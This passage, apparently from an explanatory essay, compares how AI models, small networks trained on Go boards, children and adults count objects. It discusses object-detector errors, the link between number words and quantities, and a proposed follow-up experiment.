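A model with tools could do the same by running an object detector and counting the boxes it draws. Even if it adds them exactly, the total can still be wrong if the detector finds the wrong things. Hou and colleagues also tested three systems built specially for counting. On a chequered background, the systems mistook squares for objects, and one was wrong by an average of 406, although no picture contained more than 40 objects. Vo and colleagues, by contrast, found that models used their tools too little, apparently because they were too confident in the usual answer.

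### Quantity without the right word

The small network trained on Go boards resembles some children more than it resembles the Pirahã, who have no words for exact numbers. The network could use "75" for text and could compare a board of 75 stones with a line of text, but it couldn't give the number of stones. Similarly, the children trained to pick out "ten" animals hadn't connected the word with the quantity.

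Children avoid this problem by counting one object at a time, which works for 75 stones even though nobody can recognize 75 at a glance. Pang and colleagues recommend a shared representation of number, which might make a model better at estimating. But adults already connect quantities with words, and an adult with a Weber fraction of 0.15 who has to estimate 75 stones without counting will typically be off by about 11.

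A model that can't tell at a glance that there are 75 stones is no different from a person in that respect. They differ when both have time to count the stones one by one. A person can easily count 15 stones on a small board, while Qwen3-VL-32B failed even with written reasoning. Gemini's results with marked objects are closer to a person's, though a person who marked each of 40 clearly visible shapes would expect to get the total right more than four times in five.

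Researchers could repeat the Go-board experiment with a network that writes down the position of each stone and the next number beside it. They would again train it on boards of up to 49 stones and on text with numbers up to 99. If it then counted 75 stones correctly, the first network failed because it lacked a procedure for going through the stones. If it still stopped at 49, it would have learned to imitate short lists. If it passed, researchers could test it on 100 stones, which would require a number word it had never used.
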